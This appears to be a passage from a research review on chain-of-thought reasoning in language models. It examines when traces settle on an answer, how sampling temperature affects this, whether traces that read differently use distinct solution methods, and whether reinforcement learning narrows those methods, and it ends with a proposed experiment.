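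Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two signals agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. The most common mismatch, accounting for 58 percent of detections, was a step where the internal signal hardly changed. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the model has settled on its answer. In one extreme case, a distilled 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 98.3 percent of a set of planning questions correctly, but the signals agreed on only a third of the steps.

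The comparison is rough because a trace counts as reaching the answer as soon as the answer's text appears, even if the trace is only listing the options. A mismatch can therefore also mean that the answer appears in the text before the model favours it. The threshold of 0.3 is low too, but the results were stable for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

Two interventions support the claim that much of this text isn't needed. When Li and colleagues replaced the text at steps that follow a commitment, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the trace at a step that follows a commitment also gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step. The second result is less convincing, because these steps probably come later than average, so cutting there leaves the model more of its reasoning.

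Even so, writing a trace often helped on these benchmarks. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, traces tended to improve accuracy more where the two signals agreed less (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation comes from the planning questions, and the rank correlation was not significant. A trace can help the model find the answer even if it is a poor record of when the answer formed.

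A trace can determine the answer early and be redundant afterwards. In the example about the actress, the name at token 34 decided the answer, and the model could probably have skipped much of what followed. Zhai and colleagues make a related distinction between a step that the model no longer needs for its answer and one that it generated in vain. Their measure shows only how much of the end of a trace the model can do without, so even when redundancy is 85 percent, the first 15 percent may still have influenced the answer.

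Experiments that pass a partial trace to another model suggest that the early part can affect the outcome. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models the openings of stronger models' traces. As little as 20 percent of a trace let the weaker model solve problems it had failed before, and Qwen3-0.6B improved even with traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different developer. A weaker model could hardly benefit from that text if the useful computation had happened only inside the stronger one.

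### Does temperature change when the answer settles?

Most of these studies drew their findings from a single temperature. Macar and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues used 0.7, and the continuations in *Forking Fast* used 1.0. Li and colleagues ran temperature checks, but took their main results from greedy decoding. This gives only one trace per question, so it can't show whether the outcome would be decided at the same point in another run.

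*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of temperatures. The study tested sixteen open models on four sets of science and mathematics questions, with 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. It recorded which answer was most common at each point because entropy alone can hide a reversal, since an 80 to 20 split has the same entropy whichever answer is ahead. In some correct traces the right answer led throughout, while in others a wrong answer led at first. Models with similar accuracy could have quite different proportions of the two.

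One study defines commitment as the earliest point in a trace from which one answer keeps at least a set share of the probability (here 80 percent) until the end. Most of its experiments used T = 0.7, but it also compared 0.2 with 1.0 for four models on GSM8K. At the higher temperature, the probability was spread over more answers, the distribution moved more between cuts in the trace, and commitment came later. Temperature had less effect on how often the leading answer changed, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the model.

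The later commitment does not necessarily mean that the traces settled later, because the experiment also changed the temperature of the continuations. Suppose that after some cut, only one choice still affects the answer, and it splits 60 to 40 at T = 1. That split is below the threshold for commitment, but continuing from the same text at T = 0.2 gives 88 to 12, which is above it.

Small samples also push back the measured commitment point. With 16 continuations, at least 13 must agree at every later cut. If an answer's true share is 90 percent, fewer than 13 will agree at about 7 percent of cuts, so over ten cuts this will happen at least once about half the time. At a higher temperature, more traces have shares in the range where this matters. The average excludes traces that never commit, which may hide part of the real delay.

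Commitment times varied widely within each combination of model and task, and this variation accounted for about 64 percent of the total variance. However, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues analysed only one trace per question, so this figure mixes differences between questions with differences between runs. Separating them requires several traces per question. Resampling every trace at both temperatures would then show whether temperature changes the point at which the text settles the answer, or only how much the remaining choices vary.

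## Whether traces that read differently use different methods

Resampling can show the point in a trace where the answer becomes settled, but not whether another run would reach that answer by a different method. Similarity scores can't reliably show this either. Someone has to read the traces and decide which step makes each solution work.

### What counts as a different method

In the tower problem from *Beyond Accuracy*, there are two red, three blue and four green cubes, and each tower uses eight of the nine. The case-by-case method counts the towers separately for each possible colour of the leftover cube.

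| Cube left out | Number of towers |
|---|---|
| Red | 8! / (1! · 3! · 4!) = 280 |
| Blue | 8! / (2! · 2! · 4!) = 420 |
| Green | 8! / (2! · 3! · 3!) = 560 |
| Total | 1,260 |

The other method pairs each tower of eight with exactly one tower of nine, so it only requires counting the ways to arrange all nine cubes, 9! / (2! · 3! · 4!), which is also 1,260. A trace that starts with green instead of red still uses the first method, because *Beyond Accuracy* defines a method by the decisive step that makes the problem solvable and ignores differences in algebra, order of calculation and level of detail.

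Some cases are less clear. GPT-5.4 started from all 6,561 ways to colour eight positions with three colours, subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour, and added back those it had subtracted twice. The coders classified this as a version of the first method, but it could reasonably count as a third method.

In another problem, the main task is to find the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². Two of the three human methods start with a number that works for 17 and adjust it by a multiple of 17. One expands the fourth power directly, and the other applies Hensel's lemma, a general theorem about such adjustments. Both lead to the same equation, yet they appear in the list as two methods. The number of methods attributed to a model therefore depends on how the coders distinguish methods, although comparisons between models or temperatures can still be fair if the coders use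 the same criteria throughout.

### How many methods models produce on request

The study used 80 problems from the American AMC and AIME competitions. Its human reference set contained 217 methods from solutions on the Art of Problem Solving website. The study gave each problem to four leading models of early 2026 with two prompts, one asking for a single solution and the other for several distinct methods. The models answered 95 to 100 percent of the problems correctly when asked for a single solution.

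The table shows the results of the second prompt. The last three columns cover 20 problems with 55 human methods. The researchers ran the prompt three times on these problems.

| Model | Valid methods, 80 problems | Human methods found, of 217 | Of 55, after one run | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 28 | 36 | 38 |
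| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 25 | 27 | 30 |

Together the models found 175 of the 217 human methods, plus 50 valid methods that weren't in the reference set. They found 36 of the 37 algebra methods but only 38 of the 53 geometry methods.

The repeated runs give a rough estimate of how many more methods each model could produce. Suppose n of the human methods are available to a model, and each appears in a given run with probability p. The expected number found is np after one run and n(1 − (1 − p)²) after two. DeepSeek's counts of 28 and 36 then imply that p is about 0.71 and n about 39, which predicts 38 methods after three runs, the observed number. GPT-5.4's counts also fit the formula, with n about 36. For Gemini and Claude, the formula predicts 37 and 27 methods after three runs, slightly below the actual 39 and 30, so these models may have some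 rarer methods left. But the differences are only two or three methods, and three runs are too few to find most rare methods.

These counts show what the models can write when asked for alternatives, but not how often a model would choose each method if it were only asked to solve the problem. The methods in one response also aren't independent samples, because once the first has produced 1,260, the model can fit the later ones to that answer. The prompt may also affect the reasoning, since Claude's accuracy fell from 95 percent with the first prompt to 86 percent with the second.

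The coders also worked from short descriptions and lists of key steps, not from the reasoning that preceded them. The models mostly ran at their providers' default settings, and the study didn't vary temperature, so it offers no direct evidence about how sampling settings affect methods.

The method labels are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model labeled all 924 solutions and agreed on 85 percent of them. Human coders resolved the disagreements. They also checked 261 solutions on which the models had agreed, and chose the same label as the models for 85 percent of those. This level of agreement is good enough to compare totals, but a rare method is hard to distinguish from a labeling error.

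### Different presentation, same arithmetic

Traces can look like independent solutions even when they contain the same calculation. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, collected five solutions per question from each of five models at T = 0.7. Each solution used a different prompt template, with instructions such as checking the work or comparing the problem with a simpler one. The variety therefore came from both the prompts and sampling.

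The same model then compared pairs of its own solutions and chose the better one in each pair. Each of five rounds used four pairs, drawn at random so that they linked all five solutions. From these choices the method estimates a distribution π over the solutions, which gives larger shares to those the model prefers. With H for entropy and M for the number of rounds, the scores are

ambiguity = (1/M) Σₘ H(πₘ)

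instability = H(average of πₘ) − ambiguity

Ambiguity is high when the model hardly prefers any solution over the others. Instability is high when its preferences change from round to round.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to multiply −9,999,999,999,999 by −1, add 1, and apply six minus signs to the result. One of its five solutions verified every step, another was written as questions and answers, and a third split the task into parts. All five did equivalent arithmetic and noted that six is even, so the result stayed positive. Instability was only 0.001, and ambiguity was 1.607, just below the maximum of ln 5, or 1.609.

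High ambiguity is poor evidence that a model has several methods. On mathematical tasks, ambiguity was generally higher for questions that the models answered correctly. Chaudhury and colleagues say this is consistent with several plausible solution paths competing, but their own example suggests a simpler explanation: five correct write-ups of the same calculation are hard to rank.

In a second example, six minus signs stood in front of an expression equal to 100,000, and the model had to add 1 to the result. The correct answer is 100,001, but all five solutions gave −99,999. Two of them counted five outer minus signs instead of six. Another included an inner sign and counted seven. A fourth gave no count, and the fifth eventually counted six but started from −100,000. Instability was 0.035, much higher than in the first example.

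These errors differ, but the method is probably the same in all five cases, which is to find the size of the product, decide its sign and add 1. A mistake about the sign can only turn 100,000 into −100,000, so different sign errors lead to the same final answer of −99,999. The identical wrong answers therefore don't show that the model's answer was fixed in advance.

The two scores can help find unreliable answers, particularly when combined with answer entropy. When the researchers replaced the model's choices with random ones on a set of arithmetic problems, both scores became much worse at this. But the scores measure preferences, and a model can consistently prefer one presentation of a method over another, or have no preference between two different methods.

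### Habits that distinguish models

Another approach is to look for features of reasoning that reveal which model wrote a trace. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, compared twelve open reasoning models in pairs. A separate language model read two traces on the same question and described how they differed. It then looked for those features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier used them to predict which model wrote each one. When the classifier made a mistake, the language model proposed more features.

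The classifier was right 80 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty. On the harder science and mathematics questions, recording only whether a feature was present often wasn't enough to tell models apart, even when they were built from different base models. Recording how often each feature occurred improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that models may use similar strategies on hard questions but use them at different rates.

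This fits the hypothesis that models choose among several routes with different probabilities, but many of the features are habits rather than methods. For example, small Qwen3 models often re-evaluated the same information, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checked the format of its answer. The models also ran at temperatures from 0.6 to 0.8, following their developers' recommendations where available, so some differences in frequency could come from the settings.

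Traces that differ strikingly in style may still use the same method. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, which ByteDance trained to reason about code, wrote a Python function for 20 percent of the questions in MATH-500. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning on only 2 percent, and those questions contained code for a diagram. On one question about the divisors of 284, Seed-Coder wrote a program and Qwen3 calculated directly, but both relied on the same mathematical idea.

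Chen and colleagues also tested whether such habits affect answers. They had smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add or remove steps to match habits associated with correct answers, and expand the summaries back into full traces. This improved the accuracy of three of the four models on graduate-level science questions. Traces expanded from unedited summaries did worse, so the edits seem to have mattered. This is evidence that the answer depends on the trace, at least on these questions.

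### Does training narrow the range of methods?

The classifier had more trouble telling apart models built from the same base model, which suggests that later training leaves many reasoning habits in place. That training can still change how often a model uses them. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and normally gives no extra reward for reaching them by a second method.

Suppose a model uses method A in 70 percent of runs and method B in 30 percent, and A succeeds 75 percent of the time and B 67 percent. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies a method's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. B's share falls to about 4 percent after 20 rounds and 0.5 percent after 40, even though B is almost as reliable as A. Real training algorithms often limit how far a model can move from its starting point, so the decline may be slower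 or stop earlier.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed, and most of it concerns how many problems models solve, not how many methods they use. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one run per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many runs. They conclude that training made successful traces more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

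*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for a small reasoning model trained for much longer on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed in every run. The gains were smaller or absent on some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, so the two results may differ partly because the tasks and lengths of training differed.

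Neither result directly shows whether the models lost or gained methods. A model that always solves the tower problem by cases no longer uses the one-to-one mapping, but its pass@k on that problem is still perfect. A model could also solve more problems by applying a single method more reliably.

Dang and colleagues' count of distinct sequences of operations is still the closest measurement of methods, and it fell with longer training. But they trained on worked solutions, which may affect variety differently from training with rewards for correct answers.

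### Why a higher temperature may not recover a rare method

In the example, training has reduced B's share to 0.4 percent. If the model chooses between A and B at a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases B's share to only 2.4 percent. Restoring the original 30 percent would take a temperature of about 6.6, far above the point where a model's text normally becomes incoherent.

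The higher temperature also makes B less likely to succeed once the model has chosen it. If B has the twenty risky steps of the earlier calculation, its success rate falls from 67 to 24 percent at T = 1.5. The model starts B about six times as often at that temperature, but the share of runs that complete it correctly only roughly doubles, from about one in 390 to one in 175. Top-p at 0.95 would remove B altogether at either temperature.

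Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Two models with the same average entropy can have high entropy at different points in their traces. In one, probability may be split between methods, and in the other only between wordings or between a correct digit and a wrong one.

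The model may still be able to use the method. Dang and colleagues, for instance, recovered more variety by averaging weights than by raising the temperature. Prompting for another method may also work, because it directly changes the probabilities of the opening tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* can't show how well that works for rare methods, because it doesn't report how often each method appeared without such a prompt.

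### An experiment that would settle the question

To test this directly, researchers would generate many separate runs per problem at each temperature and label the method in every trace. They should prompt the model only for a solution and choose problems with at least two sound methods that people have already written out. An open model, run without truncation, would let them control the settings and read the whole trace.

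Running 40 problems 200 times at each of four temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3, would produce 32,000 traces. A method that the model uses in 2 percent of runs on a problem would have a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once in that problem's 200 runs at a given temperature. For a method used in 10 percent of runs, the standard error of the estimated share would be about two percentage points.

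The coders shouldn't know the temperature or the model, since they might expect more variety at high temperatures. Removing the final answer would stop them from judging a method by whether it succeeded. They would need a separate label for traces that never settle on a method and for text that has become incoherent, so that they don't count these as new methods.

Coding errors could make a model seem to use methods it never used. If coders labeled method A as method B in 15 percent of traces, a model that always used A would seem to use B in 15 percent of runs. People should therefore read every trace with a rare label and a random sample of the rest.

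The researchers could then split the runs at each temperature into two random halves and compare the share of runs that use each method. If the shares differ more between temperatures than between halves at the same temperature, temperature affects the choice of method. If one method accounts for nearly every coherent trace at all four temperatures, the model has a strongly preferred method for that problem, even if the wording varies.

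Repeating the experiment on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training narrows the range of methods. To tell whether the trained model rarely uses method B or can no longer use it, the researchers could give the model an opening that commits it to B and count how often it completes the solution. They could also change an intermediate result, for example by replacing the 280 in the tower problem with 290. If the model relies on the written calculation and doesn't correct the change, its answer should rise from 1,260 to 1,270.
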